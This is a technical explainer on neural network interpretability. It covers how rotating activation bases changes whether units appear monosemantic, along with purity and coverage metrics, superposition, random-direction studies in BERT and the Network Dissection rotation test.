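# How the choice of basis affects whether neural network activations appear to encode single concepts

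## Activations, coordinate systems and how concept purity is measured

An artificial neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation vector, and each entry is the activation of one neuron. Interpretability researchers try to work out what information these vectors carry. An obvious first step is to look at one neuron at a time and see which inputs increase its activation.

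A single neuron often responds to more than one concept. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars, an example that Anthropic (2023) used in arguing that neurons are not natural units for human understanding. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one concept monosemantic. But the same activations can also be described along axes that don't match individual neurons. Changing the axes may separate concepts that were mixed, but it may also turn a unit that encoded one concept into a mixture. Researchers still disagree about how much of the mixing comes from the network and how much from the choice of axes.

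### Directions, projections and rotations

A layer with m neurons produces an activation vector h, which is a point in m-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector u of length one. The projection of h onto u is the inner product u·h = u₁h₁ + … + uₘhₘ, a single number that measures how far h extends along u. A neuron's activation is the projection of h onto that neuron's axis, the vector with a 1 in the neuron's place and zeros elsewhere. These m axes are among the infinitely many directions onto which h can be projected.

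A basis is a set of directions that serve as coordinates. Strictly, it has exactly m directions, none of which is a linear combination of the others, but interpretability researchers also use the word for sets with more directions than dimensions. A rotation, which here includes reflections, replaces the neuron axes with another m perpendicular directions. If the rows of a matrix Q are these new directions, written as unit vectors, then the new coordinates are Qh. Because QᵀQ is the identity matrix, (Qx)·(Qy) = x·y for any two vectors x and y, so rotation preserves all lengths and angles. Multiplying by Qᵀ recovers the original coordinates, so no information is lost.

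A rotation Q also need not change what the network computes. If the next layer begins by multiplying h by a weight matrix W, we can store Qh instead of h and replace W with WQᵀ. The product is then (WQᵀ)(Qh) = Wh, so the rest of the network is unaffected. Two networks can therefore differ in every activation of a layer and still compute the same function, which means that input-output behaviour alone cannot determine which set of axes is correct.

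In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the argument applies to the whole network. Each transformer block reads from and writes to a running sum of vectors called the residual stream. It takes the stream's current value x and adds W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is the nonlinear step. Rotating the stream to Qx and changing W_in to W_in Qᵀ and W_out to Q W_out makes the block add Q W_out σ(W_in x). This is the original update rotated by Q, so the stream stays consistently rotated from one block to the next. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this works for any σ, because the input weights cancel Q before the nonlinearity and the output weights restore it afterwards.

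*QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models in 4-bit arithmetic, relies on rotating the activations between blocks without changing the model's output. Only normalisation complicates this. RMSNorm, which rescales a vector by its overall size, works the same after a rotation once engineers fold its per-coordinate scale factors into the neighbouring weights. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of all the coordinates, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), so engineers have to rewrite it before they rotate the activations.

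Rotating the axes before a nonlinearity and rotating them back afterward generally changes the result. For example, the common nonlinearity ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). This is the main reason to think that the neurons inside a transformer's feed-forward (MLP) blocks form a privileged basis, one that the architecture treats differently from other directions. Their activations can still be described along rotated axes after the nonlinearity if the next weight matrix compensates, although the network computed them neuron by neuron.

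### Purity and coverage

Here, a unit is any single coordinate in any basis, and an input activates the unit if the coordinate's value exceeds some threshold. Concept purity is the degree to which a unit responds to one concept and nothing else. Its simplest measure is P(concept | active), the share of activating inputs that contain the concept. Coverage is P(active | concept), the share of the concept's instances that activate the unit.

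*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example that separates the two. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron activates on the first three. Four concepts are candidates for what it encodes. The last column gives intersection over union (IoU), the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and contain the concept, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

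| Candidate concept | Purity | Coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Purity cannot separate "pet" from "animal", since everything that activates the neuron is an animal, and coverage cannot separate "pet" from "dog". The names of these ratios are inconsistent in the literature. Most authors treat the unit as a detector of the concept, so they call purity "precision" and coverage "recall". Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as a predictor of the unit, so they call purity "recall" and coverage "precision".

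A unit in a real network can be very pure yet respond strongly to only a small fraction of a concept's images. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined a unit in the image classifier AlexNet and found that 98% of the 60 images that activated it most were monarch butterflies. An earlier rule counted any unit above 75% as an object detector, so this unit qualified as a butterfly detector. Yet only 59 of the 1,241 butterfly images activated the unit as strongly as those top 60 images did, and 72 of the 1,241 did not activate it at all.

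Elements of learned dictionaries can also be fairly pure yet miss some instances of their concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active elements of a dictionary of directions. In one SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an element that tracks words starting with S fairly well but does not activate on "short". An element specific to that word carries the information instead. Among the SAEs they tested for this model, those with more elements active at a time tended to have first-letter elements with better coverage but lower purity.

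Both ratios also require a human-supplied concept to check against. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as the set of its instances, so the inputs that activate any unit form a concept, whether or not it has a name. They studied 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and, for each letter of the alphabet, examined the narrowest unit that fired on 70% of the words or word fragments beginning with that letter. The tokens that activated the unit were nearly the same as those beginning with the letter in only 5% of cases. A unit for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and the letter units generally favoured tokens with the letter in second place. The concept seems to be something like "this letter near the start". Such a unit is impure when scored against the label "starts with b" but might not be when scored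 against a description nobody had written down, which is why Zhang and colleagues call polysemanticity relative to the human vocabulary.

### Two concepts in a plane, then three

Take a layer with just two neurons and two concepts, say "written in French" and "about law". Suppose the network encodes French along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and law along (1, −1)/√2, which are perpendicular. A text that is French to degree a and legal to degree b produces

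h = ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2).

Neuron 1 rises with both concepts, while neuron 2 rises with French and falls with law. Both look mixed, and neither value alone reveals a or b. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which equals a, and (h₁ − h₂)/√2, which equals b. Each new coordinate is perfectly pure and has full coverage, although the network has not changed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the same 45-degree rotation to show that mixing in neurons can be a property of the coordinate system.

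Even here, what a neuron appears to encode depends on which activations someone inspects. Someone who looked only at neuron 2's highest activations would find French texts unrelated to law and might conclude that the neuron encodes only French. Neuron 1's highest activations come from French legal texts, so the same person might well call it a French-law neuron.

If three concepts lie in the same plane, 120 degrees apart, along w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2), the inner product of any two is −1/2. The direction of a coordinate that responded only to w₁ would have to be perpendicular to both w₂ and w₃, but these two span the plane, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. The same holds for the other two concepts, so no rotation of the axes can produce a coordinate that responds to exactly one of the three.

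Projecting onto all three directions and then setting negative values to zero gives the plane three pure coordinates. If only concept 1 is present, at strength t, the projections are t, −t/2 and −t/2, which become t, 0 and 0. By symmetry, the same holds for the other two concepts, at every strength.

Concepts interfere with each other when they occur together. With concept 1 at strength 3 and concept 2 at strength 1, the projections are 2.5, −0.5 and −2, so the readout misses concept 2. With all three at equal strength, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), the same point as an input with no concept at all, and no method can tell those inputs apart from their activations. The arrangement is useful only if concepts are sparse, that is, rarely present.

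Shi and colleagues quantify this with a still smaller case, in which two concepts share one neuron. One concept adds 1 to the neuron's value, the other subtracts 1, and each is present independently with probability p. Taking the positive part for one concept and the negative part for the other recovers both, except when they coincide and cancel, which happens with probability p². Each concept has variance p(1 − p), so this method recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about 95% at p = 0.05. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the concepts are, so a weak result from a linear readout is poor evidence that a concept is absent.

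### Polysemanticity without superposition

The neurons are polysemantic in both of these planes, but only the plane with three concepts is in superposition, meaning that it encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all perpendicular. Polysemanticity depends on how particular axes respond, so rotating the axes can create or remove it. Rotation does not affect superposition, because it leaves the angles between the concepts' own directions unchanged. The formal definition that Shi and colleagues adopt requires that the concepts' directions overlap and that a single decoder recover every concept to a stated accuracy, with no reference to neurons. French and law fail the overlap condition even though the neurons are polysemantic.

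If concepts are perpendicular to one another but not aligned with the neurons, the right rotation gives each concept its own axis. If they are in superposition, any rotation leaves some of them mixed, and separating them requires a set with more directions than dimensions.

Small trained networks show both conditions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which set out the superposition account, describes one such network that had a neuron for each feature when every feature was present in roughly half of the inputs or more. When features were present in about 20 to 50% of inputs, the most important ones still had their own neurons, but three others shared two neurons. One of the three pointed along (1, 1), and the other two pointed in opposite directions at right angles to it. This is the French-and-law arrangement with a third concept directly opposite law.

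Mixed neurons can have causes other than superposition and axes that don't line up with the features. Bereska and Gavves (2024) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that noise during training, such as dropout (randomly switching neurons off), can spread a single feature redundantly over several neurons. Mixed neurons also appear in toy models that have enough neurons to give each concept its own. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model, so a mixed neuron is not by itself evidence of superposition.

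### Four ways to measure purity

Perhaps the most common check is to collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether they have something in common. Researchers can use human raters or a formula for this. The monosemanticity score in *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) averages the similarity between every pair of activating inputs, giving more weight to the strongly activating ones. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) instead describes each input by the set of SAE elements active on it, and compares the elements two inputs share with those that distinguish them. This method needs no labels, but it measures similarity with the same SAE it is evaluating.

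Coherence scores of this kind don't measure coverage, because they exclude instances of the concept that fail to activate the unit. Scores based only on the strongest activations also omit the inputs that activate the unit moderately, which matter for neuron 2 in the French-and-law example. A pattern among the top examples is also weak evidence, because random directions can show one too.

A second family of measures compares activations with labelled data. Network Dissection, a 2017 method for image models, computes the intersection over union (IoU) between the pixels where a unit is active and the pixels that annotators have marked with a concept. It accepts a unit as a detector at a score of only 0.04. *Beyond the Hard Budget* defines class purity as the share of activating inputs that belong to the most common class among them, with each input counted equally or weighted by its activation.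 The class selectivity index is the mean activation for the class that activates the unit most on average, minus the mean for everything else, divided by the sum of the two means.

These measures can disagree sharply about the same unit, so a claim that units are "highly selective" means little unless it names the measure. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a unit that fires on ten cat pictures and nothing else. Its selectivity index is 1, the maximum, because its average activation for all other classes is zero, but its precision is 0.11. In one layer of AlexNet, Gale and colleagues counted 1,487 units with a selectivity index above 0.9 and only 14 whose top 60 images were more than 90% one class.

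Labels also miss any concept that is not on the list, such as the letters near the start of a word. A single threshold or average discards the strength of the response. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) tries to address this by comparing the whole distribution of a unit's activations for each concept and scoring how far apart the distributions are. This recovers some of the lost information, but it arguably measures something other than purity, because a unit that responded weakly to one concept and strongly to another would score well despite responding to both.

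Automated explanation scores, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, use free text instead of a fixed list of labels. A language model writes a short description of what activates the unit. A model then predicts the unit's activations from the description alone, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. A unit that mixes several unrelated concepts should score badly, because a short description will probably cover only some of them.

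A correlation score depends heavily on which inputs are used to compute it. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by deliberately corrupting the concept labels. They deleted half of a concept's labels at random in one test and doubled the number of labels by adding false ones in another. A sound metric's score should fall in both tests. Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve fell reliably in both. Purity used alone never fell when they added false labels, because a broader label such as "animal" scores as well as "pet". Correlation over all inputs fell for 99.9% of units in that test. It fell for only 60% when computed on half top-activating and half random inputs, a sample that takes less compute and that many explanation scores use. Passing both tests is a minimum requirement and does not show that a metric measures what a network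 represents.

The fourth approach treats a single unit as a classifier. It predicts that the concept is present whenever the unit's activation exceeds a chosen threshold, then counts the mistakes. The usual summary is F1, the harmonic mean of purity and coverage, which is high only if both are high. The S element in Gemma-2-2B has an F1 of 0.81, while the butterfly unit has an F1 of about 0.09 at the threshold set by its top 60 images.

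Accuracy is a misleading measure when concepts are rare, since a unit that never fires is 99% accurate on a concept present in 1% of inputs. Informedness, a more careful statistic, can mislead in the same way. It is the share of butterflies above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. At the threshold that maximises informedness, the butterfly unit scores 0.82, yet more than 99% of the images above that threshold are not butterflies, because other images outnumber butterflies several hundred to one.

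Classification penalises both kinds of error and is probably the most informative of the four measures for comparing bases, provided that the concept has good labels. Like the others, it shows only that someone can read the concept from the unit. Testing whether the network does so too requires experiments that alter the activations.

### The coordinate systems under comparison

Researchers have applied these measures to several kinds of basis. Neuron axes are the coordinates in which the network's code stores the activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the projections are as statistically independent as possible. A sparse dictionary, usually learned by an SAE, typically has more directions than dimensions and uses only a few of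 them to rebuild each activation vector. A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one concept, and its weights define a direction. Random directions do not depend on the data or the network's training, so they serve as the baseline for the others.

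## The view that no direction is special: random projections

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports that the inputs that project furthest along a random direction in activation space seem to have as much in common as the inputs that most activate a single neuron. If a network kept each concept on its own neuron, the inputs found using a random direction should have little in common. The paper concludes that the semantic information in a network's upper layers lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in individual units.

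There are reasons to find this view plausible before looking at any inputs. The next layer usually begins by multiplying h by a weight matrix. This amounts to projecting h onto each row of the matrix, and the rows can point in any direction. Szegedy and colleagues also drew on word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words, in which directions capture relations and analogies. If a model uses such vectors only through their inner products, two training runs can produce the same geometry with different coordinates, so it would be surprising if any single coordinate meant something by itself.

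*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) extends this idea to transformers. It proposes that transformers with the same architecture but different random initializations learn to compute the same function, up to a rotation of the residual stream. Only directions tied to input or output weights that the models share stay fixed. The experiments range from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, so it's unclear whether the hypothesis holds for large models.

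### Top images for neurons and for random directions

Before 2013, researchers interpreted a neuron i by looking at the images whose activations h had the largest projection eᵢ·h onto the neuron's axis eᵢ. Szegedy and colleagues ran the same search with a random vector v in place of eᵢ, using images the network had not seen in training.

Szegedy et al. began with a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The images that most activated one neuron were 0s, 5s and 6s, which they described as sharing a round lower stroke. The images that scored highest along one random direction were all 2s, which they described as sharing a loop at the lower left. They repeated the comparison on AlexNet with photographs, and both neurons and random directions gave sets of images that looked meaningful.

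This is weak evidence that neurons and random directions are equally meaningful. Szegedy and colleagues judged a few rows of images by eye, without blind raters or rows of randomly chosen images for comparison. Some of their descriptions were loose, such as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", which fits many digits. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a study of the image classifier GoogLeNet, reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

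### Why extreme inputs look alike

Two inputs can have large projections onto the same direction and still be dissimilar. Suppose a layer has 768 dimensions and its activations form a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction. Of 200,000 inputs, the top ten along any one direction would be roughly four standard deviations out. They would have similar values along that direction but unrelated values in the other 767 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between any two of them would average about 4²/768, or 0.02, and the ten would look like a random selection.

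Real activations are less evenly spread, because inputs with similar content tend to have similar activations and so form clusters. An input's projection onto a direction is the projection of its cluster's centre plus the projection of its offset from that centre. If the clusters are tight, the cluster whose centre lies furthest along the direction supplies most of the top examples.

If eight tight clusters are evenly spaced around a circle, each cluster lies furthest along every direction within 22.5 degrees of it. The top examples for nearly every direction in the plane therefore come from a single cluster, although only eight directions point straight at one.

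The coherence doesn't extend far down the ranking of examples. For a direction 10 degrees away from one cluster, that cluster's projection is 0.98 times the circle's radius, and the next two clusters' projections are 0.82 and 0.57 times the radius. Looking only at the top examples therefore shows one kind of content, even though three kinds have projections above half the maximum.

A random direction or a neuron can therefore have coherent top examples even if the network doesn't use it. Szegedy and colleagues may well have described the images accurately, but the images can't establish that the network treats all directions alike.

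### Neurons and random directions in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran a more careful comparison on Google's language model BERT. They used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. Each sentence's activation vector was the 768 numbers in BERT's final layer at the marker that opens the input. For each randomly chosen neuron or random direction, they took the ten sentences from one dataset whose vectors had the largest projections onto it.

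Two annotators examined each set of ten sentences and noted any property that at least three of them shared, from subject matter to length. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether a set contained top-activating or random sentences.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
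| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were also about equally strong, covering an average of 6.8 sentences out of ten for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, against 5.1 for random sets. But the samples are so small that a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction would be easy to miss, and Bolukbasi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The "neurons" are also coordinates of a transformer block's output, where no nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, so the result is poor evidence about the neurons inside MLP blocks.

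The concept a neuron appeared to encode often changed with the dataset. Among Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they described events and opened with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found it just as common among random directions.

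Clustering by dataset explains much of this. A linear classifier identified a sentence's dataset with high accuracy, so each dataset occupies its own region of the space and has its own extreme sentences in any direction. Across all neurons and pairs of datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one dataset scored higher than every top sentence from the other, so pooling the two would have shown only one of the patterns.

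Outliers and annotators also contributed to the illusion. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10% of questions. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they saw, from an average of 0.56 per direction for one annotator to 1.6 for another.

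### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model might represent a concept. A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point in the space. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region where a particular dataset's sentences lie. A local concept has no such direction. Sentences about mathematics, for example, might sit close together without becoming steadily more mathematical along any direction.

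They looked for directions by sorting sentences into five equal groups according to a neuron's activation. They then checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group, which would happen by chance 1.7% of the time. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets, still far more than chance would produce in four independent tests. So BERT seems to have some global directions, but most of the trends depend on the dataset. The words that most often showed trends were common ones such as "can", "is" and "are", perhaps because frequent words give the test more data.

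To test for local concepts, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the similarity among a direction's top ten sentences with the similarity between each of those sentences and its nearest neighbours in the full space. If the top ten came from a single neighbourhood, the two distributions should match, giving an overlap of 1. The average overlap was 0.026 for directions that annotators had found meaningful and 0.010 for the others (p = 0.0004). They conclude that the patterns arise primarily from local geometry. The higher overlap for meaningful directions suggests that clusters contribute, but "primarily" seems too strong for an overlap below 3%.

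### Interpretability without coordinates

If the axes are arbitrary, one response is to interpret only properties that don't depend on them. Which properties these are depends on which changes of coordinates are allowed. Rotations preserve clusters and the accuracy of a linear probe. Invertible linear maps can also stretch the space, which changes distances and angles but not which inputs a linear classifier can separate.

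If any smooth, reversible change of coordinates is allowed, very few properties of a layer are preserved. One is the number of dimensions on which the layer's output depends. Suppose a layer turns 512 numbers x into 512 new numbers f(x), but f(x) = F(G(x)), where G(x) has only 22 numbers. The matrix of partial derivatives of f then has rank at most 22 at every point, and no change of coordinates alters its rank. Topological features are also preserved, such as whether the inputs that produce the same output form a line or a loop. Sparsity is not preserved, because some choice of coordinates always makes the layer's function sparse, so finding a sparse description would reveal nothing about the network.

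*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that this freedom can mislead in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The method matches parts of the network's activations to the algorithm's variables and intervenes on them. Without limits on how activations may encode those variables, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network under mild conditions. In the paper's experiments, even randomly initialised networks produced near-perfect scores. Restricting the match to linear maps is one remedy, but it makes sense only if there is reason to think the network encodes the variables linearly.

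### Nonlinearities that act on one neuron at a time

The main objection to treating all directions alike is that elementwise nonlinearities, such as ReLU, treat them differently. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies the invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every x. If such an A changes the coordinates before the ReLU, later weights can compensate.

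The answer follows from a few inputs, where aᵢ is the i-th column of A. The input −eᵢ gives ReLU(−aᵢ) = 0, so aᵢ has no negative entries, and the input eᵢ then gives Beᵢ = aᵢ. The input eᵢ − eⱼ gives ReLU(aᵢ − aⱼ) = aᵢ, which is possible only if aⱼ is zero wherever aᵢ is positive. Each row of A therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, and that entry is positive. So A can reorder and rescale neurons but can't mix them, which rules out every rotation that isn't just a reordering.

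Godfrey and colleagues checked this on a small image classifier. They transformed the activations just before a ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. Accuracy recovered much better after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested whether ReLU affects interpretability. *Network Dissection* (2017) had reported that rotating a layer's axes reduced the number of units that matched human concepts. Godfrey's group found the same drop in ResNet-50, another image classifier, but not in a version they trained without ReLU on its residual outputs. In ConvNeXt, which also has no nonlinearity there, the number of matching units rose with rotation. These two networks had far fewer matches before rotation, but the comparison still suggests that ReLU is why neurons match concepts more often than rotated directions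 do.

If neuron axes were arbitrary, separately trained networks should match no better along them than along random axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image classifiers trained from different random starting points and found that they matched better along their neuron axes than after a random rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) also concludes that the basis matters, but adds that networks can reach the same accuracy with different bases. The view that no direction is special is therefore easiest to defend for the residual stream and hardest for activations immediately after an elementwise nonlinearity.

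### The rest of the activation range

Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis covered only a subset of inputs and did not explain the network's behaviour on the rest. Those other inputs account for most of a neuron's effect. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off ResNet-50's neurons one at a time and measured how much the network's predictions changed for each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for an average of only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% for 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

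The apparent concept can also broaden or shift as activation falls. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE element whose strongest activations concern nuclear weapons, while weaker ones seem to involve international conflict in general. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generated images that activated one visual feature to different degrees. Images with low activation showed green, court-like surfaces with line markings, and images with high activation showed a tennis ball, so the label "tennis ball" would fit only the high-activation images.

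Top examples can also fail to reveal a concept that a direction does encode. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) built directions for 334 known concepts by taking the average activations of texts with each concept and subtracting the average activations of texts without it. They then searched a corpus of 10 million tokens for the eight passages that best matched each direction. A language model that saw these passages picked the right concept from ten candidates 61% of the time. When it instead saw passages written by a model trained to produce text matching the direction, it picked the right concept 96% of the time. So if a direction's top examples are incoherent, the reason may only be that the corpus contains no good ones.

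Adding a direction to a model's activations can reveal differences that are not visible in top examples. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tested random directions and SAE elements this way at three layers of a language model. Depending on the layer, 69 to 85% of the random directions that passed an initial filter had no distinct effect on the output, compared with 21 to 26% of the SAE elements. This is evidence that some directions are special, but not that neuron axes are among them.

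## The view that individual neurons are the natural units

Researchers who study single neurons need neuron axes to match concepts more often than other directions do, even if some neurons encode several concepts. They also need a reason to expect this, and the usual one is that networks apply their nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims within this view. The first, about content, is that neuron axes line up with features that people can interpret. The paper reviews earlier studies that describe neurons for number agreement and, in work by Gurnee and colleagues, for particular natural or programming languages. The second claim, about convergence, is that the same axes recur in networks trained independently. Either could be true without the other, since two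 networks might have neurons that are equally selective but for different concepts.

### Why training might align concepts with neurons

A basis is privileged if the architecture or training treats its directions differently from others. By the test in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a basis is not privileged if the network's existing weights can absorb any invertible change of coordinates. Word vectors have no privileged basis by this test, because the table that stores them and the weights that multiply them can absorb the change. Hidden layers with ReLU do have one, because Godfrey and colleagues proved that only reorderings and positive rescalings can pass through a ReLU.

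A poor choice of axes can prevent a layer from passing on values correctly. For example, suppose a layer with two neurons has to pass on how French a text is (a) and how legal it is (b), and neither value is ever negative. If each concept has its own neuron, ReLU leaves both values unchanged, so (a, b) = (1, 3) stays (1, 3).

If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the neurons compute (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The same text then gives (2.83, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (2.83, 0). Rotating back gives (2, 2), which represents the text as more French and less legal than it is. Texts with original values of (2, 2) and (0, 4) also produce (2.83, 0), so no later layer can distinguish the three.

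If the task depends on the difference, gradient descent can reduce the network's errors by giving each concept its own neuron, but it can also do so in other ways. A third neuron that computes (b − a)/√2 would preserve the lost information. Adding a constant of 5 to the second neuron would too, as long as a later layer subtracts it. The second neuron would then stay positive for all three texts, so ReLU would have no effect on them, and without that effect any rotation works equally well.

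Superposition also makes concepts less likely to align with individual neurons, because a layer that encodes more concepts than it has neurons can't give each concept its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* therefore treats a privileged basis as necessary for asking whether neurons are interpretable, but not as a guarantee that they are.

The example also suggests which neurons should be purest. When only one neuron in a group is positive, it carries the information alone, but several neurons that are positive together can share it in any mixture. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that neurons whose activity more closely followed the average of the other neurons tended to have lower interpretability scores, which fits this prediction. This is only a correlation, and a neuron that responds to many things would follow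 the average even if this explanation were wrong.

### The Network Dissection rotation test

David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues used *Network Dissection* to test whether neurons match concepts better than random directions do. If training has aligned concepts with neurons, rotating the axes should reduce the number of concepts the units match. If most directions in activation space correspond to some concept, rotation should change which concepts the units match but not how many.

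They measured the number as follows:

1. They took an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million images in 205 scene categories such as kitchens and living rooms. They examined the 256 units of conv5, its last convolutional layer. Each unit produces a coarse map of where in the image it responds.
2. For each unit, they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceeded, counting every position in every test image.
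3. They enlarged the maps to the size of the images and marked all pixels above the threshold.
4. They compared the marked pixels with Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. The score for a unit and a concept was the intersection over union (IoU) across the whole collection.
5. They called a unit a detector if its best IoU was above 0.04, and gave it only that best label. The score for the layer was the number of different concepts detected.

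Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation Q to the 256-dimensional activations f(x) and scored the units of Qf(x) in the same way. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. They also tried partial rotations Q^α, with α ranging from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation), and found that the units matched fewer concepts as the rotation increased.

The rotation did not reduce what the layer could do, because the rest of the network can undo it. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also checked whether a network could learn from rotated activations. They froze an AlexNet up to the pooling step after conv5 and retrained the remaining layers from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one.

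That rotation came after the ReLU. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Davis Brown, Nikhil Vyas and colleagues instead rotated the inputs to the nonlinearity, as Godfrey and colleagues did, but at one layer after another. They started with a small image classifier that had 92% accuracy. After each rotation, they froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Retraining did not restore the accuracy, which fell about as much as it did when the frozen layers were replaced with random weights.

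### Coherent top images and low overlap scores

The 80% drop in *Network Dissection* seems to conflict with Szegedy and colleagues' observation that random directions find images as coherent as those for neurons, but this may be because the two tests cover different parts of the data. Szegedy and colleagues looked at a few images at the extreme end of each direction, which can easily all come from a single cluster of similar images. The 0.5% threshold in *Network Dissection* includes much weaker activations. AlexNet's conv5 maps have 13 × 13 positions, so each unit is above its threshold at almost one position per image on average.

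IoU also penalises missed instances. A direction whose top ten images all show heads gets a low score if it misses most heads elsewhere, or if it responds to many other things at slightly lower activations. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that the best head detector among the rotated units had top images that looked highly consistent, but it had a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the best single neuron.

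Both results can be right because, for many directions, the inputs that activate them most strongly have something in common, while far fewer directions pick out a labelled concept across a whole dataset. The second property is closer to what people usually mean when they say that a unit encodes a concept, although an IoU of 0.04 shows it only very weakly. At that score, if the marked area and the concept's area are the same size, only about 8% of each overlaps.

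### Labels, repeated rotations and better bases

One objection is that the test can only find concepts labelled in Broden, so a rotated unit might respond cleanly to an unlabelled concept and still count as a failure. The fixed threshold also excludes some labelled concepts. A unit marks roughly 0.5% of pixels, so if a concept covers more than an eighth of all pixels, the unit's IoU can't reach 0.04 even if every pixel it marks falls on the concept.

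Human ratings give some idea of how much the label set matters. Bau and colleagues tested only neurons that people had already found interpretable. They showed raters 15 highlighted images per neuron and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In AlexNet's first layer, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the phrases written by people. In conv5, they accepted 71% and 91%. The automatic labels are poor for early layers but reasonably good for conv5, the layer that Bau and colleagues rotated.

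These limits also apply to both sets of axes. They could explain the drop only if rotated units responded to unlabelled concepts much more often than neurons do. That seems unlikely to explain a drop of 80%, though raters would have to judge rotated units as well to rule it out. A smaller problem is that the score counts distinct concepts, so it would fall if many rotated units matched the same few concepts, even if just as many units matched a concept.

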